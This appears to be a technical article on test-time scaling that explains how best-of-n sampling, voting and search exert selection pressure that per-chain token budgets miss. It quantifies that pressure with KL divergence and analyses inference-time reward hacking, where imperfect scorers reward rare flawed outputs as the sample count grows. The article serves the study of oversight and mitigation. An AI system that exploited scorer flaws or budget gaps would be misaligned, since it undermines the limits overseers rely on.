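# Parallel Sampling, Voting and Search: Optimization That the Length of One Reasoning Chain Does Not Show

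## Chains, token budgets and selection among samples

Parallel sampling, voting and search can improve a language model's answers without changing the model. The system writes several attempts at one problem, then picks one, takes a vote, or builds on those that look promising. Researchers call these methods, along with longer step-by-step reasoning, *test-time scaling*. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) describes this as using more computation when answering to improve performance.

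The most familiar limits on how much computation such a system uses on a problem apply to one reasoning chain at a time. Parallel methods generate many chains, so limiting each one does not by itself limit the total.

### How a model writes, and why two runs differ

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes the text so far as input and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the answer or the text reaches a length limit. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, with lower temperatures favoring them more.

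Two runs on the same prompt diverge quickly. Suppose that at every step the most likely token has a probability of 90% and one alternative has the other 10%. Two independent runs then have an 82% chance of picking the same token at each step, so the chance that they still match after 20 steps is only about 2%. Once the texts differ, the probabilities for all later tokens differ too. One run may set up an equation while the other tries small cases, and they may well reach different answers.

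A model's output for the same prompt can still vary with the randomness turned off. Software can take the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. But Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that numerical precision, or the way a server batches its requests, can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from that token.

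A model has a distribution over possible answers to a prompt rather than a single answer. These answers vary in likelihood and quality, and choosing among samples changes which ones reach the user.

### Reasoning chains and the limits on them

Most current models write out intermediate work before they answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, defines a reasoning model as one that outputs this step-by-step work, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" too literally. A *chain* is one continuous run of tokens that a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Its API hides these tokens, but customers pay for them.

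Developers get two kinds of control over the length of a chain, and the two work quite differently.

Effort settings are soft token budgets. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page for the Claude models, lists five levels from "low" to "max" and describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still thinks about hard enough problems, but less than it would at a higher level. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini models have similar scales.

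A maximum token count is a hard limit on the reasoning and the visible reply combined, and generation stops when the text reaches it. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the serving infrastructure enforces this cutoff without changing how the model allocates its thinking. A chain that hits the limit in the middle of a thought breaks off there, so the customer may pay for thousands of tokens of reasoning and get no answer.

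Other methods enforce a token budget more gently. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes *budget forcing*, in which software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage once the chain has used up its budget, so that the model has to give its best answer so far. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models treat a numerical thinking budget as a soft upper limit. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, the default limit is 8,192 tokens if the developer doesn't set one.

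These numerical limits all apply per chain. A *per-chain token budget* limits how many tokens each chain may contain, but not how many chains there are. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar limit in Claude. When Claude works with tools, it sends a request, gets a result back and sends another. Each request has its own maximum, so the maximum does not limit the total tokens used in the turn.

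### What the length of a chain does indicate

A long chain is some evidence that the system optimized hard. Every token requires another pass through the network, so a chain's length is the number of steps of computation the model took in sequence. Models also do much of their comparing in writing. They try an approach, notice that it fails and start again, which takes tokens. A chain of 200 tokens is too short for a written comparison of fifty plans. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) remark in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* that the field widely treats token count as a direct proxy for the computation a model does when answering.

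*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models tend to use more reasoning tokens on problems that take people longer. This link does not seem to be general, since *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) looked for it in tasks with invented words and mostly did not find it.

A per-chain token budget is a reasonable limit for a system that writes one chain and delivers it, because it caps how much written reasoning can go into the answer.

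The length of a reasoning chain is only a rough gauge of optimization. A long chain may repeat itself, and Chen and colleagues argue that raw token counts are an unreliable measure of reasoning quality. A more basic problem is that length measures the work done rather than the outcome, which is what optimization concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring an optimizing process by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved. A smaller fraction means stronger optimization. The later *Towards Measures of Optimisation* adds a default distribution, which describes what would have happened if the optimizer had not acted.

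When a system chooses among samples, the obvious default to compare it against is what the model would write in a single try. By that standard, a system that reliably delivers answers of a kind the model produces once in a thousand tries has optimized a good deal, whether it used one very long chain or a thousand short ones.

### Longest chain, total tokens, selection pressure

Suppose a system has a limit of 8,000 tokens per chain, and every chain reaches that limit. The system answers a question once with a single chain, then answers it again by writing 64 chains, scoring them all and delivering the best. In both cases, the delivered chain and the longest chain logged are 8,000 tokens long, and both runs stay within a per-chain budget.

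The second time, however, the system generated 512,000 tokens, and the delivered answer is no longer typical of the model. On average, the scoring method ranks it in about the top two percent of what the model writes. *Total tokens* means all the tokens generated for one delivered output, including those in discarded chains. *Selection pressure* means how far choosing among candidates shifts the delivered outputs away from what the model would produce in one try.

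Token budget and selection are easy to confuse because drawing more samples usually increases both. In the example, the system could instead write 64 full-length chains and return one at random, which uses many tokens without any selection. It could also write 64 chains of only 125 tokens each and return the best, using 8,000 tokens in total, exactly as many as the single long chain.

| What the system does | Longest chain | Total tokens | Selection |
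|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one chain and delivers it | 8,000 | 8,000 | None |
| Writes 64 chains, delivers the best | 8,000 | 512,000 | Best of 64 |
| Writes 64 chains, delivers one at random | 8,000 | 512,000 | None |
| Writes 64 short chains, delivers the best | 125 | 8,000 | Best of 64 |

The chains in the last row would probably be worse even before selection, because 125 tokens leaves little room for reasoning. Selection pressure is relative to what the model writes under the same token limit, so it measures how selective the system was, not how good the chains were.

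Chain length and chain count can also be varied separately in practice, as in *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026), a study of small models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

The token totals in the table leave out scoring, which can take considerable compute when a language model does it. Hariri and colleagues want scoring counted, along with every discarded token. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), few studies count selection or verification in the same budget as generation, so a published budget may well understate the compute used to produce an answer.

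### Scorers, and what they are supposed to measure

A photographer takes 64 pictures of a family at the same shutter speed and hands over one print. Nothing in the print shows that there were 63 others. If the photographer chooses carefully, the family gets a much better picture than a single shot would have given them.

If the camera picks the portrait with a smile detector, it will usually pick a good one, because smiles and good portraits tend to go together. But eventually someone will sneeze with their teeth bared, and the detector will score that frame as the widest smile and select it. The more pictures the photographer takes, the more likely they are to include such a frame.

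A system that chooses among a model's outputs has the same parts. The outputs are the *candidates*, and whatever ranks them is the *scorer*. The scorer may be a test suite that runs a piece of code, a verifier that checks a proof, another language model acting as judge, or a *reward model*, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The score is the *proxy reward* (the smile detector's reading), and the quality it is meant to measure is the *true reward* (whether the family wants the picture on the wall).

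Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a reward model is an imperfect proxy, so optimizing it too much can hurt the true objective. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The same strong selection is useful when the scorer is good.

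Researchers measure that pressure with *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Each output that the selecting system delivers has a ratio, its probability under that system divided by its probability in a single try by the model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over everything the system delivers. If selection changes nothing, the result is zero. If every delivered output has become twice as probable, the result is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

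OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this KL divergence as a measure of "how much optimization we have done". If a system draws samples until one falls in a chosen set and delivers that one, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in the set. For a probability of one in a hundred, it is about 4.6 nats. This is Yudkowsky's idea of the small target, with the model's own output distribution as the baseline.

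The figure is at most about 3.2 nats for the system that returns the best of 64 candidates, and zero for the system that answers once. The formula for this bound depends only on the number of candidates, not on the length of the chains.

### Four ways to use more than one chain

*Best-of-n*, the method in the example, draws n candidates and delivers the one with the highest score. *Majority voting* draws n chains and delivers the most common final answer, so it requires counting but no separate scorer. *Verifier-guided tree search* selects before solutions are complete, extending partial solutions in several ways, scoring the extensions and continuing only from the promising ones. *Parallel branches* are chains or subagents (further copies of a model, each with a part of the job) that run side by side within one request and contribute to a common result. Tillman lists the number of agents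 and the length of the chain as separate ways for a model to use computation.

All four can stay within a per-chain budget while the number of chains grows without limit. How much optimization such a budget misses depends on more than the number of chains. Selecting among sixty-four chains can produce an answer that the model would hardly ever give on its own, if the chains differ in ways that affect their scores. If they all come out the same, the scorer has nothing to choose between, however many tokens they used.

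## How strongly picking the best of n samples selects

The figure of 3.2 nats for the best of 64 candidates comes from a short calculation about ranks. It uses nothing about the model, the prompt or the scorer, so the same formula applies to poems, proofs and computer programs. The result is an upper bound on how strongly best-of-n selects, and the true figure is sometimes much lower.

### From scores to ranks

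For a given prompt, an output's rank u is the share of single tries that score below it. An output with a rank of 0.9 scores higher than 90% of tries. We assume for now that the model has so many possible outputs, all with different scores, that two candidates never tie. The rank of a single try is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because by definition a tenth of all tries land in the top tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on.

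Best-of-n delivers the candidate with the highest rank. That rank is below some value u only if all n candidates rank below u. For one candidate the probability of this is u, so for n independent candidates it is u^n. The derivative of u^n is the density of the winner's rank, which shows how likely each rank is:

density of the winner's rank = n u^(n−1)

A single try has a density of 1 at every rank, so the expression is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at rank u. With 64 candidates, the factor is 64 at the top rank and falls to 1 at a rank of about 0.936. Selection therefore makes outputs in the top 6.4% more likely and all others less likely, and it almost never picks a median output.

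The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over everything the system delivers. The logarithm has two parts, log n and (n−1) log u. The first is the same for every winner. For the second, the average of log u over the winners is the integral of n u^(n−1) log u from 0 to 1, and integration by parts gives −1/n. Adding the parts gives the standard formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

If every winner came from the very top of the ranking, the result would be log n. Most winners rank slightly lower, which reduces the result by nearly one nat.

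This calculation depends only on the order of the scores, so a scorer that slightly prefers one answer has the same effect as one that strongly prefers it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study that trained models to write summaries people like, lists this as one advantage of best-of-n and gives the formula in a footnote. Gao and colleagues later used the formula to compute the horizontal axis for their best-of-n experiments.

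| Candidates (n) | KL by the formula, in nats | Average rank of the winner | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.985 | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.999 | 3.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.999999 | 4.87 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its first three values come from a lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The other two use an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which covers sample sizes up to 100 million.

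The average rank, n/(n+1), is also the probability that the best of n candidates outscores a single answer from the same model. Each of the n+1 outputs is equally likely to score highest, and n of them are candidates. With four candidates, the best one beats the single answer 80% of the time, as judged by the scorer.

### Few possible outputs, or tied scores

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, ICML 2025) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Researchers had treated it as exact for years.

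The error comes from assuming that the ranking is continuous. A language model has a finite set of possible outputs, and each one takes up a stretch of the rank scale as wide as its probability. If the model answers "Paris" 95% of the time, that answer covers 95% of the scale. The formula counts picking a sample from the top of that stretch over one from the bottom as selection, but both samples are "Paris", so the choice changes nothing.

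The error depends on how often candidates are identical. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent candidates are identical. For 64 candidates the multiplier is 8,064, so the overstatement is below 0.01 nats if fewer than about one in 800,000 pairs match. Long chains of reasoning probably meet that condition easily, but short factual answers don't. In experiments with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at about 20 candidates for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

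Tied scores have the same effect, even when the tied texts differ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the proof to scorers that give many outputs the same score, and the formula is again an upper bound.

A test suite that only passes or fails a program is the extreme case. Suppose 1% of the programs a model writes pass, and the system draws 64 and delivers a passing one if there is any, choosing at random among equals. The probability that all 64 fail is 0.99^64, or 52.6%. The system therefore delivers a passing program 47.4% of the time, up from 1%, and a failing one 52.6% of the time, down from 99%. The KL divergence is

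0.474 × log(0.474/0.01) + 0.526 × log(0.526/0.99) ≈ 1.5 nats

The formula gives 3.17. More than half of the time, all 64 samples fail and the scorer cannot distinguish between them, so the system delivers a typical failing program.

| Candidates (n) | Formula | True KL, half of outputs pass | True KL, 1% of outputs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 1.50 |
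| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.69 | 4.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

The values in the two right-hand columns cannot exceed the negative logarithm of the pass rate. Once the system almost always finds a passing program, further samples use more compute without making the selection stronger. Beirami and colleagues use the half-and-half case as an example of a gap that grows without limit, since the formula keeps rising while the true figure stays below log 2.

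These numbers depend on how the system breaks ties. If it picks the shorter of two passing programs, length becomes part of the score. The ranking is then fine-grained again, and the selection pressure rises back towards the value the formula gives, with much of the added pressure favoring short programs. A developer who describes the scorer as "the tests" would miss the effect of length.

### Estimating the pressure from the delivered output

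Nobody can list all the outputs of a real model to compute the exact figure. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the number of candidates and ε, the probability that a single try would have produced the delivered output. The software can compute ε by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens. Write q for 1 − (1−ε)^n, the chance that this output turns up at least once among n candidates. The estimate is

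(1−ε)^n × [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + q log(q/ε)

The last term covers the delivered output, treated as a single block at the top of the ranking. The rest of the expression is the ordinary calculation for everything below that block. The result is close to the standard formula when ε is far smaller than 1/n. When ε is far larger than 1/n, the result is close to log(1/ε) and stops growing with n.

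A toy case shows that the estimate is accurate on average but noisy on any single run. Suppose a model can write only "yes", with probability 1%, or "no", and the scorer scores "yes" higher. With 64 candidates, the estimate is 3.17 nats when the system returns "yes" and 0.01 when it returns "no". Neither is close to the true value of 1.50, but the average over many runs is 1.51. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average never falls below the true value. They have not proved it, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases support it.

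The estimate assumes that different outputs have different scores, which isn't true in the programming example. Thousands of different programs may pass the same tests, each with a tiny probability. The estimate would then be about 3.17 nats, when the true value is 1.5. With a pass/fail scorer, it is better to measure the pass rate and use the two-line calculation above.

### At most n times as likely

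Averages can hide what happens to a particular output, but a simpler bound applies to each one. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n candidates. If each candidate is that output with probability p, the probability that at least one of them is cannot exceed np.

The bound holds for any scorer, whether a perfect verifier, a broken reward model or a malicious judge, and with or without ties, because the proof doesn't depend on the scorer. It also holds for any group of outputs, such as all correct proofs of a theorem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves the same limit and uses it to show that best-of-n can increase a scorer's error rate in pairwise comparisons at most n-fold.

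Best-of-n can therefore return only outputs the model could already write. *BOND* (2024), a method for training models to imitate best-of-n, describes the sampling as a reweighting of the original distribution, so an output with probability zero keeps probability zero. If a model would write a certain proof once in a billion tries, best-of-64 returns it at most about once in 16 million runs, and a system would need about 700 million samples for an even chance of generating it at least once.

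Picking the best of n samples only returns outputs the model could already write, but people rarely know how likely each output is. Someone who tries a model twenty times will probably never see an output that it writes once in a thousand samples. If the scorer ranks that output first, picking the best of 1,024 samples returns it 64% of the time. To the user, it looks like a new ability or a new fault. A test that samples once will usually miss a rare harmful output that this selection could return often.

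The bound also requires that every candidate be sampled from the original prompt. A system that shows the model its earlier attempts and asks for a better one samples from a different distribution. If a system selects after every step, as tree search does, the factors from each step can multiply.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines the optimization power of an outcome as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of random outcomes that are at least as good. If only one in 1,024 random outcomes would equal or beat it, the outcome has 10 bits of optimization power. The measure is easy to apply to best-of-n because p is 1−u for a sampled output of rank u.

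Yudkowsky's measure gives a higher value than KL divergence. The best of n candidates scores an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats on his measure over many runs. For 64 candidates, that is 4.74 nats (6.8 bits), while the KL formula gives 3.17 nats (4.6 bits).

Part of the difference is luck. A single try with no selection still averages 1.4 bits of optimization power, because some tries come out well by chance and this counts as optimization under Yudkowsky's measure. The KL divergence of the same system is zero. KL divergence is more useful for judging a sampling system because it describes the procedure over all its runs, while Yudkowsky's number describes one outcome, and a limit should not depend on whether a particular answer was lucky.

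The two measures agree exactly for a system that keeps drawing samples until one passes a pass/fail test, because all passing outputs count as equally good. With a 1% pass rate, both give 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. Such a system needs 100 samples on average, while picking the best of 100 gives at most 3.6 nats, so retrying selects more strongly for the same average number of samples. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n has lower KL divergence for a given win rate against single samples, while retrying raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

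Retry loops are common in software and have no specified n, but a log of the number of tries M in each run is enough to estimate how strongly they select. Beirami and colleagues prove that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), averaged over runs, equals the KL divergence.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. An answer found on the first attempt scores the same as an equally good one found on the thousandth. One of them later suggested using "power" for how improbable the result is and "effort" or "pressure" for the work of the search. In those terms, token counts measure effort, and KL divergence is closer to a measure of power.

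### Does n matter much if pressure grows with its logarithm?

Doubling the number of candidates adds about 0.7 nats at most, whether from 64 to 128 or from half a million to a million. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. OpenAI calls this slow growth the main limitation of best-of-n and considers the method suitable only for a small amount of optimization. On this view, a budget that ignores n misses little, because even large increases in n add few nats.

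The divergence grows only logarithmically with n, but a nat is itself a logarithmic unit, so a few nats can describe a large change. At 3.17 nats, outputs from the top 6.4% of the model's range make up 98.5% of what the system delivers, and someone reading the delivered answers would see almost none of the model's ordinary work. The first few samples add the most selection. Four candidates take as much compute to generate as one chain of four times the length, and the best of them averages a full standard deviation above the mean.

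The logarithm is the wrong measure for rare outputs. An output's probability grows almost in proportion to n as long as the output is much rarer than one in n and the scorer ranks it first. In the example with the 1% pass rate, going from 64 candidates to 1,024 raises the share of passing programs from 47% to more than 99.99%, even though the standard formula rises by less than 2.8 nats.

How far the top score rises depends on the tails of the score distribution, meaning how common extreme scores are. Mroueh proves that if the tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve, the average gain in standard deviations is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. For the best of 64 candidates with normally distributed scores, the limit is 2.52 and the actual gain is 2.34. No other selection method can exceed the limit at the same KL divergence, but the gain can exceed it if the tails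 are heavier. If scores follow an exponential distribution, which has heavier tails, the best of 64 averages 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million averages 13.4, compared with 4.87 for a bell curve.

So the objection holds when the scores are well-behaved and the system already draws thousands of samples, because another doubling then changes little. It is much weaker for the step from one sample to a few dozen, and it fails when a rare output gets the highest score. Whether people also like that output depends on how good the scorer is.

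### Nats from sampling and nats from training

KL divergence also measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point, but equal divergence does not imply that training and sampling have applied equal optimization. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI reports typically reaching around 10 nats with it, in settings such as summarization, before the true objective starts to fall. Picking the best of about 60,000 samples gives the same divergence.

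Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same progress on the score. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the last step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had similarly found that, at equal average scores, people judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but the trained model was farther from the original model.

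KL divergence counts every change, including changes that have nothing to do with the score. Suppose a model independently picks British or American spelling at random for each of ten words in a text, and training makes it always choose British. The divergence is ten times log 2, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the divergence from picking the best of 1,024 candidates, yet the text is no better or worse. Gao and colleagues point out that, conversely, a tiny but well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence.

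Best-of-n wastes little in this way, because it changes probabilities only according to score. It often comes close to the distribution with the highest average score possible at the same KL divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for a single-step output, the two coincide only when the scores have one particular exponential shape. In the paper's simplified model of long texts, the gap per token shrinks to zero as the text gets longer, but only if the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, which no real system could manage. With few possible outputs, the match can be poor. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs in which best-of-n stays clearly below the best attainable score until n reaches about 50.

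The objection therefore applies to comparing best-of-n with a trained model by KL divergence. Ranking two best-of-n systems this way is still sound if they use the same model, prompts and scorer. For comparisons with a trained model, Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as another possible measure, since both methods directly increase it. The two methods look much more alike by that measure.

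A figure in nats is also incomplete without the model it is measured from. *BOND* trains a model to reproduce its own best-of-n distribution with a single sample. If the training works perfectly, one chain from the new model is as strongly selected as the best of n chains from the old one, but its KL divergence from the new model is zero.

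## Best-of-n with an imperfect scorer

A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. With few candidates, the winner is usually better than a typical answer even if the scorer is mediocre. As n grows, the winning score rises, and very high scores tend to include the scorer's largest overestimates.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner overpays.

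### Normal noise and a rare large error

Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a scorer reports this quality plus independent noise with the same distribution. Noise then accounts for half of the variance in the scores, and Gao and colleagues show that in such a case it also accounts for half of the winning score on average. The highest-scoring of 64 candidates has an average score of 3.3, of which 1.7 is quality and the rest is noise.

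A second scorer is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining answer has a flaw that earns it a score of 10 regardless of its quality, which is 0 on average. With probability 0.999^n, none of the n candidates has this flaw, and the system delivers the best one. Otherwise, it delivers a flawed answer of average quality.

| Candidates (n) | Normal noise: winner's score | Normal noise: true quality | Rare error: winner's score | Rare error: true quality |
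|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Normal noise in the scorer makes selection less effective, but more candidates still help. When the scorer makes rare errors, true quality peaks at about 2.3 near 130 candidates and then falls, while the selected answer's score keeps rising. At a million candidates, the selected answers are no better on average than a single try.

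The second scorer looks much better in an ordinary test. Its mean squared error is about 0.1, compared with 1 for the noisy scorer, and a sample of 300 random answers has a 74% chance of including no flawed answers. A developer who picked it for that reason would get better answers up to about 350 candidates and worse ones beyond that. A scorer's accuracy on typical answers is therefore a poor guide to how many candidates it can safely choose among.

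### Errors that leave the ranking unchanged

Some scorer errors do no harm at any n because they leave the ranking of candidates unchanged. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every score. Best-of-n still picks the same winner as it would with the true reward. The constant can even differ between prompts, since best-of-n compares only candidates for the same prompt. A scorer that doubles every score or compresses the top of the scale is also harmless, as long as better answers still score higher.

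Best-of-n chooses by rank, so it would pick the same answer if every score rose by the same amount. A loop that retries until an answer reaches a fixed pass mark would instead accept worse answers.

### The curve fitted by Gao and colleagues

Measuring the decline requires many judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote the candidates, a proxy picked the winner, and the gold model scored it.

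They write d for the square root of the KL divergence, which they computed from n with the standard formula. The gold score of the winner followed the curve

gold score = d(a − b d)

where zero is the average score of a single try, and a and b are constants for a given scorer. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Since d is a square root, the gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. If the gold score peaked at 64 candidates, or 3.17 nats, it would take about 870,000 candidates to lose the whole gain. Best-of-n can thus overshoot the peak by a fair amount and still deliver better answers than a single try.

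Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with 60,000. With larger proxies, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of parameter count, and gold scores were better overall. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance at any size. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

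Normally distributed noise cannot explain a decline, as the first example shows. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The gold model is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues point out that reward models correlate substantially with each other, so the curve for human judges could look different. Gao and colleagues also advise against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer, which their models could not do.

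Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that rises by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

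Their theory also suggests that the divergence worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. A sensible limit on n therefore depends on how the scorer was trained and should change when the scorer changes.

### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true reward may change as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that any bounded true reward has at most one turning point.

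That claim is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and that when answers are ranked by score, the top 0.01% are right, the rest of the top 1% are wrong, the rest of the upper half are right, and the lower half are wrong. The highest-scoring candidate is right 93% of the time with 6 candidates, only 6% of the time with 500, and almost always with 100,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true quality first rises and then falls with the score rank, as it does in many experiments. A developer who doesn't know whether this condition holds can't infer from a few values of n what will happen at larger ones.

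Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for finding the best n, called *HedgeTune*. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The software sorts the answers by proxy score and converts their positions to ranks u between 0 and 1. With r(u) for the true reward at rank u, it then solves

∫ r(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

over all ranks from 0 to 1. The left side is the rate at which average true reward changes as n increases, so it is zero at a peak.

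The method needs true scores at least once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger judge that would take too much compute to run on every candidate. The calibration set must also include enough top-ranked answers. In the rare-error example, a set of 300 answers would probably miss the flaw, and true reward would appear to rise without limit. Even a good calibration gives one n for all prompts, though true reward may peak at a different n for each prompt.

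### Soft best-of-n

Another option is to keep n large and choose less greedily. *Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates with scores s₁ to sₙ and picks candidate i with probability

exp(λ sᵢ) / [exp(λ s₁) + … + exp(λ sₙ)]

At λ = 0, the choice is random. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a limit on its selection pressure. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most

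log [n / (1 + (n−1) exp(−λR))]

For large n, this approaches λR. With λR = 2, even a million candidates give at most 2 nats, compared with up to 12.8 for ordinary best-of-n. The developer can therefore set the pressure separately from the number of samples.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They used a proxy that was correct except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship between score and quality. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 or more candidates. Aminian and colleagues likewise found that soft best-of-n helps most when the scorer is poor.

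Soft best-of-n helps much less against an error that is large compared with the normal spread of scores. If one of 64 candidates in the rare-error example is flawed and scores 10, soft best-of-n at λ = 1 still picks it more than 99% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.3 reduces this to about 23% but loses almost all of the benefit of selection, because the other answers it picks have an average quality of only about 0.3, compared with 2.3 for the best of 64.

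### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on how much harm the scorer's errors can do. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single try. If the scorer's root-mean-square error on single tries is ε, the mean squared error among winners is therefore at most nε², and the typical error can grow to √n × ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with a typical error of 0.05 could be off by 0.4 on the best of 64. From 400 candidates on, the bound guarantees nothing because it covers the whole scale.

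More candidates are also more likely to include a good answer, so the full bound has one part that shrinks with n and another that grows. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow with √n in some cases. In these worst cases, the errors fall on rare answers with high scores. The normal-noise example shows no decline, even though its ε is large.

The remedy follows a principle called *pessimism*, trusting a high score less where the scorer is likely to be wrong. The algorithm sets a cutoff and weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds it, giving no weight to answers below. It then samples again, accepting answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. A parameter limits how much more likely any answer can become, regardless of n.

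Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given setting of this parameter, performance cannot fall below a fixed level as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, but their method showed no such decline. However, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. They consider it too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers as much as bad ones.

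Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on atypical answers, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at 512.

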